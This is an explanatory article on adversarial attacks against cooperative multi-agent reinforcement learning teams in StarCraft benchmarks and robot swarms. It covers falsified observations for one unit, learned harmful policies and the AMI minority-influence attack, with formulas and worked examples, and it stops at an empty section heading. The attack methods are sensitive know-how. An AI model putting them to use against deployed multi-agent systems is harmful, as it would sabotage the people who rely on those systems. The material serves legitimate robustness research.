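# How one compromised agent can defeat a cooperative reinforcement learning team

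## Cooperative teams, the StarCraft benchmark and what an attacker can change

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (cooperative MARL) trains several agents, by trial and error, to maximise a shared reward. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action and is usually a neural network. Researchers have tried such teams on traffic lights, self-driving cars and mobile-phone base stations, but they usually test them on a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II, which well-trained teams now win almost every time.

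Those win rates describe teams in which every member works as trained. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) began the study of teams in which one member does not, in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They falsified the observations of one unit in a team of five, and the team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. The other four units still had their trained policies and true observations. Is losing one working unit enough to cause this collapse, or do the other four also play worse because of what the fifth does? Does the collapse still happen when the attacker has only one agent in 27, or only a few time steps in a game?

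### The team problem

Researchers write the task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has $n$ agents and a true state $s$ of the world. At each time step agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i = O(s, i)$, which covers only part of the state, and picks an action $a_i$. The choices of all the agents form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, and the whole team receives a single number, the reward $r(s, \mathbf{a})$. An agent can remember, so its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i)$ depends on its own history $\tau_i$ of observations and actions. Training searches for the set of policies with the highest expected return,

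$$J(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right],$$

where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The agents share a single reward, so no one can tell from a low reward which agent was at fault. An attacker who wants to hurt the team only has to lower that one number. The next state depends on every agent's action, so one agent's behaviour changes what the others later observe.

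Finding the best possible team policy is impractical for all but small problems. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) notes that solving a finite Dec-POMDP exactly is NEXP-complete, which means it takes roughly doubly exponential time, whereas the problem for a single decision-maker who sees the whole state can be solved in polynomial time. Training instead produces a team that does well in the situations it met during training, with no guarantee of how it will do if one member suddenly behaves in a way that no member did during training.

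### Training together, acting apart

Most methods train the team with more information than the agents will have once deployed. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm has access to the full state and to every agent's history, but each finished policy takes only its own agent's history as input. Amato traces the idea to the team decision theory of the 1950s and remarks that nobody has formally defined it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the dominant approach to cooperative MARL. This matters for the attack experiments because a deployed agent cannot check its observations against the full state, and it learns of a teammate's odd behaviour only through those observations.

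Two training methods recur throughout the attack literature, QMIX and MAPPO, and they differ in the part that exists only for training.

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, gave each agent a network that estimates a value $Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$ for every action open to it. During training, a mixing network combines the values of the agents' chosen actions into one team value, $Q_{tot}$, and the algorithm adjusts all the networks together until $Q_{tot}$ agrees with the rewards the team actually collects. The full state enters here and nowhere else: small auxiliary networks turn $s$ into the weights of the mixing network, and they always produce weights of zero or more. That restriction guarantees

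$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i,$$

so a rise in one agent's value can never lower the team's. If every agent simply takes the action with its own highest value, the team has therefore also found the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$, and it can do without the mixing network once training is over. An earlier method, value decomposition networks (VDN), used a plain sum in place of the mixing network. The restriction has a price. QMIX cannot exactly represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at that same moment.

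MAPPO is the multi-agent form of Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard method for training single agents. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with two networks. The policy network takes an agent's own observation and gives a probability for each action. The critic network uses global information to estimate how much reward the team can expect from its current situation. The critic steadies the learning signal and is used only during training. When agents have the same kinds of observations and actions, Yu and colleagues let them all share one set of weights. This speeds up learning, but it also means that an attacker who copies one agent's network has copied its teammates' networks too.

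To change what an agent does, an attacker has to alter which action has the highest value if the agent was trained with QMIX, or shift the action probabilities if it was trained with MAPPO.

### The StarCraft battles

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) leaves out the economy and base-building of the full game and keeps only the fighting. The version that Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues released with *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) has 22 maps. Each learned agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in scripted opponent controls the entire enemy army. A battle ends when one army has no units left or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat.

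An agent's observation is a list of numbers rather than an image. For each unit within a sight range of 9, it gives the distance, relative position, health, shield and, on maps with mixed armies, unit type. It also covers the agent's own health and the terrain around it, and Samvelyan and colleagues include the last actions of visible allies. Dead units and units out of sight both appear as zeros, so an agent cannot tell whether a missing teammate has died or moved away. A compromised agent, the team member whose observations or actions the attacker controls, can therefore change what its teammates observe by standing somewhere unusual or leaving their sight range, without tampering with their sensors.

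An agent can move north, south, east or west, stop, or attack one enemy within a shooting range of 6. Healing units heal an ally instead of attacking, and dead units can do nothing. An agent has between 7 and 70 actions, depending on the map. An attacker who takes over a unit is limited to the same actions, so they can make it leave the fight or waste time but cannot make it fire on its own side.

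Experimenters report two measures, reward and win rate. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, a lightweight reimplementation of the benchmark, spell out how the default reward works. Over a whole battle it comes to

$$20 \times \frac{\text{damage dealt} + 10 \times \text{kills} + 200 \text{ for a win}}{\text{total enemy health and shields} + 10 \times \text{number of enemies} + 200}.$$

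A perfect battle scores 20, or slightly more when enemy shields regenerate and the team shoots them down again. The team earns reward for damage even when it loses, so it can lose every game and still collect a good part of the 20 points. An attack that lowers the reward only moderately may therefore make the team lose every game. The win rate is the share of test games in which the team kills every enemy in time. Yu and colleagues used 32 games per evaluation, so each game changes the win rate by about three percentage points, and the 96.9% that often appears in their results is 31 wins in 32.

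Maps are named after their units. In 2s3z, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot, and three Zealots, which fight hand to hand; in 8m, each side has eight Marines. When the armies differ, the learned team comes first, so in 10m_vs_11m it has ten Marines against eleven. The table shows the median win rates that Yu and colleagues measured without an attacker on four maps discussed later.

| Map | Learned team | Enemy | One agent as share of team | QMIX | MAPPO |
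|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 20% | 95.3% | 100% |
| 8m | 8 Marines | 8 Marines | 12.5% | 97.7% | 100% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | 10% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | 3.7% | 39.1% | 93.8% |

The QMIX figure for the largest map compares with a median win rate of only 4% that Samvelyan and colleagues had obtained there two years earlier. Win rates before an attack vary this much with the implementation and the length of training, so a fall under attack means little without the same team's win rate before it.

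Teams win these battles by cooperating in specific ways. Marines learn to line up and concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, without firing more shots than they need to kill it. On 2s3z, Samvelyan and colleagues saw the QMIX team's Zealots step in front of the enemy Zealots to shield the more fragile Stalkers. These tactics depend on each unit being where the others have learned to expect it.

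The expectation may be quite rigid. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained MAPPO teams whose agents observed only the time step and their own identity number. On 2s3z these teams did as well as teams with full observations, because the battle begins the same way each time and a memorised sequence of moves is enough. QMIX and MAPPO teams with full observations need not have memorised anything. Still, a collapse under false observations on that map suggests a problem with how the trained networks react to misleading inputs, and perhaps with how little practice they had in games that depart from the usual course. It does not show that the team lacked information it needed, since a team can win 2s3z without observing the battle.

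The experiments also use two other simulators. The multi-agent particle environments are simple tasks in which point-like agents move about a plane and sometimes send each other signals. In one cooperative task, Spread, the agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Spread has no battles to win, so the effect of an attack is measured as lost reward.

Multi-agent MuJoCo divides the joints of a robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo among several agents, which must coordinate to make the robot walk or run. Actions are continuous values rather than choices from a fixed list, and a compromised agent may control a leg.

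### Where an attacker can enter

The oldest of the relevant techniques comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which makes one in a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

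Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ the network's error (not the team's return, as above). The gradient $\nabla_x J$ indicates whether raising or lowering each number in the input would increase the error. The method ignores the gradient's size and shifts every number by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error, so the effects of the shifts add up. One of the image classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues tested got 89.4% of such inputs wrong, with high average confidence.

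When the method is applied to an agent, $x$ is the observation and $y$ is the action the agent would have taken, and the altered observation makes that action less attractive. An attacker who wants the agent to take a particular bad action can use a targeted version, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) set out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. This version replaces $y$ with the desired action and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Many small steps usually work better than one large one. In SMAC a health reading is a fraction of the unit's maximum, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the attacker can report half health as 60%. Shifting an entry that is always 0 or 1, such as a unit's type, by the same amount gives an observation that the game could never produce.

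This is an observation attack, in which the attacker changes what an agent sees but the agent still chooses its own action. In an action attack, the attacker replaces the agent's chosen action. Given the same agent, time steps and knowledge, an action attack can do at least as much harm, because the attacker can directly order any action a deceived agent might take. An adversarial policy is one the attacker trains to make other agents fail through ordinary legal actions. The attacker can also falsify the reward, which can teach the agents the wrong behaviour while they are still learning but has no effect once the team has finished training.

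Attackers differ in what they know as well as in what they control. A white-box attacker has the target network's weights and can compute the gradient in the formula above. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) rate gradient methods as the greatest threat to neural networks in the white-box setting. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients and must rely on the agent's visible behaviour.

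Every attack also has a budget. For a falsified observation, this is a limit on the size of the change, which Schott and colleagues write as $\lVert x - x' \rVert_p \le \epsilon$. With $p = \infty$ the limit applies to each number in the observation separately, while with $p = 1$ it applies to the sum of all the changes, so values of $\epsilon$ under the two rules are not directly comparable. Budgets may also count agents or time steps. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker may interfere at most $K$ times in a game, and each time step with a changed joint action counts once, however many agents' actions changed. One attack can therefore replace several times as many actions as another with the same $K$. A threat model is a full statement of the attacker's goal, what it controls and knows, and its budget.

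Most of the experiments freeze the teammates' policies: training is over, and the weights stay as they are while the attacker works. Lin and colleagues show why this is convenient. With the teammates fixed, they become part of the environment from the compromised agent's point of view, and the attacker's task shrinks to an ordinary single-agent problem,

$$\min_{\pi_v} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a^v_t, \mathbf{a}^{-v}_t)\right],$$

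where $v$ marks the compromised agent and $\mathbf{a}^{-v}$ the actions of everyone else. Any standard reinforcement learning method can then search for the most damaging behaviour. The teammates still respond to what they observe within a game, so the compromised agent can draw them out of position, but they cannot learn from one lost game to the next that a member of the team has turned against them.

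## False observations for one StarCraft unit

Lin and colleagues used this single-agent view to attack a QMIX team on 2s3z. They chose one of the team's Stalkers in advance and falsified that unit's observations in every game.

The paper gives the team's win rate without an attack as 98.9% in the abstract and 99.8% in the results table. The abstract may have two digits swapped, because 99.8% is 499 wins in 500 games, and no whole number of wins in 500 gives 98.9%. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

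The attacker has to work out which of the Stalker's possible actions would hurt the team most at each moment, and then find a false observation that makes it choose that action. Lin and colleagues use reinforcement learning for the first step and gradients for the second.

### Why the team value is not enough

An attacker who has QMIX's mixing network might try to compute how the team value $Q_{tot}$ changes with each number in the Stalker's observation, then shift the observation in whatever direction lowers $Q_{tot}$. Lin and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot rely on this shorter method because the models are not differentiable and because it is hard to estimate the team's reward or how one agent's mistake affects it.

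Differentiability is a problem because an agent takes the action with the highest value, so its behaviour changes in jumps, when one action's value overtakes another's. Between those jumps, a small change in the observation changes the values but not the action. An attacker who pushes $Q_{tot}$ down may lower the values of all the Stalker's actions together. The network then predicts less reward, but the Stalker takes the same action and the team loses nothing.

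The attacker can avoid this by comparing actions instead of following the gradient, and picking the one with the lowest value. But the values measure the wrong thing for this purpose. QMIX fits $Q_{tot}$ to the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}', \mathbf{a}', s'),$$

where the primes mark the next time step and $\boldsymbol{\tau}'$ stands for all the agents' histories. Because of the maximum, the value of a bad action assumes the best possible play by everyone from the next step on. A single step away from the fight costs little if the Stalker comes straight back, so its value may be only slightly below that of shooting. Twenty such steps in a row could lose the battle, and no single value reflects that. The estimates are also likely to be poor in just the situations that the attacker wants to bring about. During training the agents take random actions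 some of the time, but a long run of bad actions by one agent and none of the others hardly ever comes up.

QMIX restricts its mixing network so that a rise in one agent's value can never lower the team's, and this causes a further error. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) includes a small game that illustrates it. Two agents each choose A or B. The team gets 2 if both choose A, 8 if both choose B, and 1 if they differ. QMIX learns that B is the better choice for each agent, which correctly identifies the best joint action. But the restriction then forces it to rank B at least as high as A for the first agent, whatever the second agent does. If the second agent has chosen A, the most harmful choice for the first is B, which cuts the reward from 2 to 1, but an attacker relying on the QMIX values would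 pick A.

The same restriction means the mixing network is not needed to rank the Stalker's own actions. With the other agents' actions held fixed, the action that gives the lowest $Q_{tot}$ also has the lowest value in the Stalker's own network, apart from ties. Lin and colleagues tried both ways of picking the worst action and got nearly the same results.

### Learning the most harmful action

Lin and colleagues therefore train a separate policy to find the harmful action. During this training, the attacker controls the Stalker's actions directly and plays many games in which the other four units follow their trained policies. The attacker's reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed, so this is the single-agent problem from the end of the previous section. The attacker must be able to run the game repeatedly with the real team and see the reward, but it doesn't need weights or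 gradients from any of the networks. Because the policy learns from whole games, including how the other four units react, it can find an action that does no harm by itself but sets up a loss later on.

Some harmful actions are hard to produce with a false observation. If the Stalker's network gives an action a value far below that of its first choice, the attacker will usually have to change the observation a great deal before the two swap places. The change may fail, and the Stalker then does something else. For this reason Lin and colleagues also train a regularised version of the policy, which pays a penalty for choosing actions that are hard to reach. In general form it minimises

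$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t, a^v_t, \mathbf{a}^{-v}_t) + \lambda\, c(o^v_t, a^v_t)\big)\right],$$

where $c$ is larger the harder it is to get from the Stalker's true observation $o^v_t$ to the action $a^v_t$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. With $\lambda = 0$ the penalty disappears and the policy looks only for damage. With a larger $\lambda$ it will settle for a slightly less harmful action that the attacker can produce reliably.

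Before falsifying any observations, Lin and colleagues measured how much harm the Stalker could do if the attacker replaced its actions directly. They played 500 games with each rule for choosing the replacement action. The result is an upper limit on the harm that false observations could do with the same target actions.

| What decides the Stalker's action | Team's win rate | Wins in 500 games |
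|---|---|---|
| Its trained policy, no attack | 99.8% | 499 |
| Random choice | 3.4% | 17 |
| Lowest value in its own network | 1.0% | 5 |
| Learned harmful policy | 0% | 0 |

The team lost more than 96% of its games when the Stalker just took random actions, which suggests that much of the collapse could come from losing a working Stalker. The bottom two rows are hard to tell apart by win rate because both rates are so close to zero. The difference between five wins and none in 500 games could be due to chance, and zero wins in 500 is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 0.6%.

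Under the learned policy, the reward fell by 10.65, from about 20 to about 9.35. On this map a Stalker has 160 points of health and shields and a Zealot has 150, so the enemy army has 770 in all. Under the reward formula in the previous section, a perfect battle earns 1,020 raw points, and each point of reported reward equals 51 raw points. The lost bonus for winning accounts for 3.9 of the 10.65 drop, and reduced damage and fewer kills account for the rest. The team still collects about 58% of the points available for damage and kills, so it does substantial damage even in the games it loses.

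The Stalker can do harm in only a few ways. Lee and colleagues count 11 actions on 2s3z, five of which each target a particular enemy. The game gives each agent a list of the actions available at that moment, so a false observation cannot make the Stalker fire at an enemy out of range. It can still make the Stalker hold its fire, shoot the wrong enemy, or be in the wrong place, where it might walk away from the battle or walk into it alone and die early.

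### Producing that action with a false observation

In the second step, the attacker must find a change to the observation that makes the Stalker choose the target action. Lin and colleagues point out that the observation contains few numbers to change. An agent that plays Atari games from the screen commonly receives four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and a tiny shift in each can add up to a large effect. The Stalker's network has 96 inputs, about 300 times fewer. The game supplies 80 of them on this map, and Rashid and colleagues add 11 for the agent's own last action and, where the agents share weights, five for its identity number.

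With so few inputs, each has to change by more, and it matters which ones the attacker picks. Lin and colleagues adapted an attack that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, had designed for classifiers. Instead of shifting every input by the same amount, this attack scores the inputs by how useful they are, changes only the best, and repeats. An input is useful if raising it increases the value of the target action and decreases the values of the other actions. Few inputs do both, so the attack scores them in pairs. For inputs $p$ and $q$ and target action $k$, it adds up the derivatives

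$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Q_k}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \ne k} \frac{\partial Q_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the pair's effect on the target action and $\beta$ is its combined effect on all the other actions. The attack picks the pair with the largest $-\alpha\beta$ among those with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$. The 96 inputs form 4,560 pairs, few enough to check them all.

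An invented example shows why pairs help. Suppose an agent has only two actions, attack with a value of 2.0 and retreat with a value of 1.5, and the attacker wants it to retreat. It has four inputs:

| Input (invented numbers) | Effect on retreat | Effect on attack | Passes alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest ally | +0.5 | +0.2 | No |
| Health of nearest enemy | +0.3 | −0.6 | Yes |
| Own shield | −0.2 | −0.4 | No |
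| Height of the ground | +0.1 | −0.1 | Yes |

The first input fails alone because raising it also makes attacking more attractive. Paired with the second input, it gives $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = -0.4$, for a score of 0.32, the highest of any pair. The next best pair, the second and fourth inputs, scores 0.28. Testing inputs one at a time would have excluded the first input, even though it has the strongest effect on retreating.

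The attacker then raises both inputs a little and checks whether the agent's choice has changed. If it has not, the attacker tries again with a larger step. In the example, the gap between the actions is 0.5, and raising both inputs by 1 would close it by 1.2. Suppose the steps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. After three steps, each input has risen by 0.30 and the agent still prefers to attack, by 0.14. After the fourth, the values are 1.9 for retreating and 1.8 for attacking, so the agent retreats. Each input has risen by 0.5, for a total change of 1.0. A constant step of 0.05 would have needed nine rounds and a total change of 0.9. Growing steps therefore take fewer rounds but overshoot slightly, and starting small keeps the change small when a small change is enough. The example assumes that the derivatives are constant. In a real network they change as the inputs do, so the attacker has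 to recompute them and may end up changing several different pairs of inputs.

Lin and colleagues played 100 games with each combination of target and perturbation method. When they aimed the paired attack at the actions chosen by the regularised policy, the team won no games and its reward fell by 10.62, compared with 10.65 under direct control. On this map, an attacker who can only falsify what the Stalker sees does almost as much damage as one who controls its actions.

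A simpler combination, which used the fast gradient sign method in repeated small steps and targeted the action with the lowest value in the Stalker's network, was less effective. The team still won 7.33% of its games (presumably an average over several runs, since no whole number of wins in 100 games gives that figure), and its reward fell by 8.36. Under direct control with the same target, the team won only 1.0% of its games, so some of the perturbations must have failed to produce the target action. The choice of target helps to explain why, since the lowest-valued action is last in the Stalker's own ranking. However, the two combinations differ in both target and perturbation method, so this comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from each.

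The false observations differ noticeably from the true ones. In the successful attack, the L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes to the Stalker's 96 inputs, averaged 8.33. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each input is off by 0.087, or nearly 9% of its maximum, since the game scales each reading by its maximum. An attack that works on two inputs at a time is more likely to concentrate the change. A total of 8.33 is enough to move eight inputs from 0 to 1, and the game uses eight inputs to describe each enemy, so the attacker could hide an enemy or invent one.

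The pair-scoring rule can result in observations that the game could not produce. Sixteen of the 96 inputs do not describe the battlefield, and they include the Stalker's record of its own last action and its identity number. An attacker could falsify either one. Agents that share weights use the identity number to tell their roles apart, so in principle a false one could make a Stalker behave like a Zealot. Changing these inputs would require access to the software that assembles the network's input, so tampering with a sensor would not be enough.

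### The conditions of the experiment

The 0% win rate was measured on one map, 2s3z, with one training method and one attacked unit, a Stalker that provides half of the team's ranged firepower. The result only partly carries over to other maps. When Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-ran the attack on four others in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, the teams still won between 25% and 47% of their games.

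The attacker also needs a great deal of access. The second step requires the weights of the Stalker's network, because the scores for the pairs are computed from the network's derivatives. The first step doesn't require the weights, but the attacker must be able to practise with full control of the Stalker, against the same opponent and with the same four teammates. In a simulator, this takes only computing time. Someone attacking a team of physical robots would first have to build a good simulation or find a way to practise on the robots themselves.

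Finally, the attacker may interfere at every time step, so the Stalker never gets a true observation from which it might recover. This constant interference probably matters more for a QMIX agent than for one that reacts only to the present, because a QMIX agent's network has a memory, through which a false observation can keep affecting the Stalker's choices after the step in which it arrived. The results don't show whether a few false observations at decisive moments would have had the same effect.

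### An attack that takes earlier perturbations into account

The method of Lin and colleagues plans its actions over the whole game but computes the false observation for each time step separately. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network, the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), that takes the recent history of the attack as input and produces the next perturbation directly. They used the same map and again targeted a single Stalker in a QMIX team. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, is good at picking out what matters in a long sequence.

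AAT learns from recordings of earlier attacks. In their main experiments, on Atari games and simulated robots, He and colleagues recorded 40,000 games in which simpler methods, including the fast gradient sign method and random noise, disturbed an agent's input. Each recording holds the states, the perturbations, the agent's actions and the rewards. From these the method estimates how much more harm a given perturbation $\delta$ did than could be expected in the same situation. This difference is the advantage $A$. Estimates of this kind can go badly wrong in situations that the recordings do not cover, so He and colleagues compress them:

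$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an advantage of 0.1 shrinks only to 0.09, while an advantage of 9 shrinks to 0.9. The result never exceeds $1/\lambda$, so one extreme estimate cannot dominate the training.

The transformer processes the last 5, 10 and 20 time steps in parallel and combines the results. It is trained to bring the agent's action close to the one the attacker wants while keeping the perturbation small. During an attack, another network predicts the highest advantage attainable in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match. This takes a single forward pass, with no repeated search over inputs. In the Atari and robot tasks, each perturbation took 1.5 to 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 4.3 to 9.6 for the fast gradient sign method.

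For the StarCraft test, He and colleagues followed the set-up of Lin and colleagues and averaged their results over ten random seeds. They compared AAT with five attacks that other researchers had developed for single agents. EDGE identifies the critical moments in a game, PA-AD learns in which direction to push the agent's policy, and AdvRL-GAN trains a network to generate natural-looking perturbations. TSGE uses a policy trained to deceive, and PIA sets up a contest between attacker and agent. AAT reduced both the team's reward and its win rate more than any of the five did.

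He and colleagues also compared AAT with a method they call FGSMLW, which they attribute to Lin and colleagues. They report that AAT reduced the reward by more, but don't claim that it reduced the win rate by more. Judging by its name, FGSMLW appears to be the simpler combination described above, the fast gradient sign method aimed at the lowest-valued action, which cut the reward by 8.36 in the original experiment. If so, AAT has beaten the weaker of the two original attacks. The paired attack had already cut the reward by 10.62 and left the team without a win, so a newer method could improve on it only by reducing the reward further, using a smaller perturbation or needing less access.

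AAT has no component for teammates. He et al. describe it as an attack on single agents and leave extending it to teams for later work. It still did serious damage to a team of five, as one would expect if the four frozen teammates act as part of the environment. The attacker does not need to understand how the team cooperates, as long as its training data record how the team's reward changes.

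## An attacker who takes over one teammate

When Lin and colleagues let their attacker control the Stalker directly, they rewarded it only for lowering the team's reward. It could do this by misleading the other four units or by staying out of the fight, and its training favoured neither. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack, AMI, that also rewards the compromised agent for changing what its teammates do. The name comes from social psychology, where minority influence means that a small group sways a larger one.

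AMI grew out of the adversarial policies that Gleave and colleagues trained for two-player games in 2019. In AMI, the attacker controls one member of a team but cannot choose which. It cannot alter anyone's observations and does not have the teammates' weights or gradients. It can affect the teammates only through its own agent's actions in the game.

Li and colleagues describe two difficulties that an attacker in a two-player game does not face. The teammates react to each other as well as to the compromised agent, so it is hard to tell which changes in their behaviour the attacker caused. Changing their actions also does not necessarily hurt the team. If a Marine switches from one enemy to another and the rest of the team follows, the team has lost nothing.

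### Measuring influence on a teammate

The attacker trains in a simulator where the teammates follow their fixed policies. It can't look inside their networks, so it trains its own network, $p_\phi$, to predict each teammate's next action from the current state and the actions that all the agents have just taken. This is ordinary supervised learning. After each batch of games, training adjusts the predictor to increase

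$$\sum_i \sum_t \log p_\phi(a^i_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t),$$

which is highest when the predictor gives high probability to the actions the teammates actually took.

The attacker can then estimate how much its own action $a^v_t$ affects the next action of teammate $i$. Researchers who train agents to cooperate often measure such effects by mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one agent's action reduces the uncertainty about another's. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H$. In bits, it is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a coin toss. The mutual information is the difference between two entropies:

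$$H(a^i_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}^{-v}_t) \; - \; H(a^i_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^v_t, \mathbf{a}^{-v}_t).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the teammate's next action for someone who doesn't know what the compromised agent just did. The second is the uncertainty that remains once they know. An attacker rewarded for mutual information can raise the first term or lower the second, and Li and colleagues argue that it will mostly lower the second. The teammates' policies are fixed and the attacker's is not, so the easiest course is for the attacker to choose actions after which the teammates behave predictably, which means adapting to the team instead of disrupting it.

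In an invented example, a teammate can shoot or retreat, and normally shoots. The compromised unit can either block the teammate's path all the time or alternate at random between holding its position and drifting back.

| Compromised unit's behaviour (invented) | Chance that the teammate shoots | First entropy | Second entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always blocks | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
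| Holds the line half the time, drifts back half the time | 100% or 80%, average 90% | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

Blocking disrupts the teammate far more, but mutual information ranks it lower. The first entropy alone ranks the two the right way round.

An attacker that always does the same thing in the same situation has a mutual information of zero, however much harm it does, and it may be the most harmful attacker possible. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, studied a centrally controlled team in which the attacker sees the planned actions before replacing some of them. They proved that when the team's choices depend only on the current state and time step, some non-random attack does the most harm possible.

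Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term. Maximising the first pushes the teammate's predicted choice towards a uniform distribution, in which every action is equally likely. But a teammate that acts at random may not harm the team most, so they replace the uniform distribution with a target.

### A bad action for each teammate

A second learner, which Li and colleagues call the targeted adversarial oracle, proposes the targets. It sees the full state and suggests one action for each teammate at every time step. Its suggestions never enter the game. They only change the bonus that the attacker receives, which is

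$$I_t = \sum_i d\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{a} \sim \pi_v}\big[p_\phi(a^i_{t+1} \mid s_t, \tilde{a}, \mathbf{a}^{-v}_t)\big],\; g^i_{t+1}\Big),$$

where $g^i_{t+1}$ is the target action for teammate $i$, $\pi_v$ is the attacker's policy and $d$ is larger the closer the prediction comes to the target. In StarCraft, $d$ is the negative L1 distance between the predicted probabilities and a distribution that puts everything on the target. This works out as $-2(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the target. Raising that probability from 10% to 30% therefore raises the bonus by 0.4.

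The formula averages over every action the attacker could have taken at that step, so the bonus depends little on the one it took. The bonus mainly rewards earlier actions that led to a state where the teammates are easy to push towards their targets.

The attacker maximises the combined reward

$$r^{AMI}_t = r_t + \lambda I_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for harming the team and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus. With $\lambda = 0$, AMI reduces to a plain adversarial policy. The oracle learns from $r_t$ alone, by trial and error. If a teammate responds strongly to the compromised agent, the oracle can afford an extreme target. If the teammate hardly responds, such a target achieves nothing, and the oracle learns to propose something more modest.

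Each round of training begins with a batch of games. The predictor learns from these games first, and then the oracle does. Finally, the attacker computes its combined reward and updates its policy. After training, the compromised agent no longer needs the oracle, the predictor or the full state, and it acts on its own observations like any other member of the team.

### Twelve simulated tasks

Li and colleagues tested AMI on teams trained with MAPPO in six SMAC tasks and six Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks, using five random seeds for each. The attacker always controlled the first agent. The researchers compared AMI with Gleave's method, with two refinements of that method for two-player games (one by Wu and colleagues, the other by Guo and colleagues), and with GMA, an observation attack they modified to control actions. AMI outperformed the other methods in 10 of the 12 tasks.

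The measure was the attacker's reward. In SMAC, this rises with the team's losses within a game and falls as the enemy's losses rise. In the robot tasks, it rises as the robot slows down. A higher reward doesn't show how many more games the team lost. For example, on a map where a plain adversarial policy already beats the team every time, AMI could only make the defeats heavier.

In the robot tasks, each agent controls a joint of the same body, so a badly moved joint throws the others off balance even if their controllers ignore it. An attacker's success in these tasks is therefore weaker evidence that it misled its teammates than success in the battles is.

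### Ten robots in a room

Li and colleagues then tried the attack on ten e-puck2 robots, small wheeled machines that start at random positions in an indoor arena and have to gather in one place. The team and the attacker both learned in simulation, and their policies ran on the robots unchanged. Li and colleagues know of no earlier trial of an adversarial policy on physical machines.

Over ten trials per method, the attacker's reward, which grows with the distances between the robots, averaged 5.43 higher for AMI than for the best of the other methods. AMI's advantage over each of them was statistically significant at the 5% level. The reward has no natural unit, so 5.43 can't be converted to metres. Photographs of the final positions show that under the other attacks the compromised robot drove off alone and the remaining nine gathered as usual, while under AMI one of the nine went with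 it.

The total distance between robots increases considerably if a second robot joins the compromised one. Suppose the compromised robot is at a distance $D$ from a tight group of nine. Nine pairs of robots are then separated by $D$, for a total of $9D$. If one robot leaves the group to join the compromised robot, two robots are separated from eight, which makes 16 pairs and a total of $16D$.

The robot results also separate the two kinds of harm unusually clearly. Under the earlier methods, the compromised robot left by itself, so the team only lost a member. AMI also misled one of the nine other robots. The remaining eight still completed the task, so the team did not collapse as teams did in StarCraft.

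### Late arrivals and scattered fire

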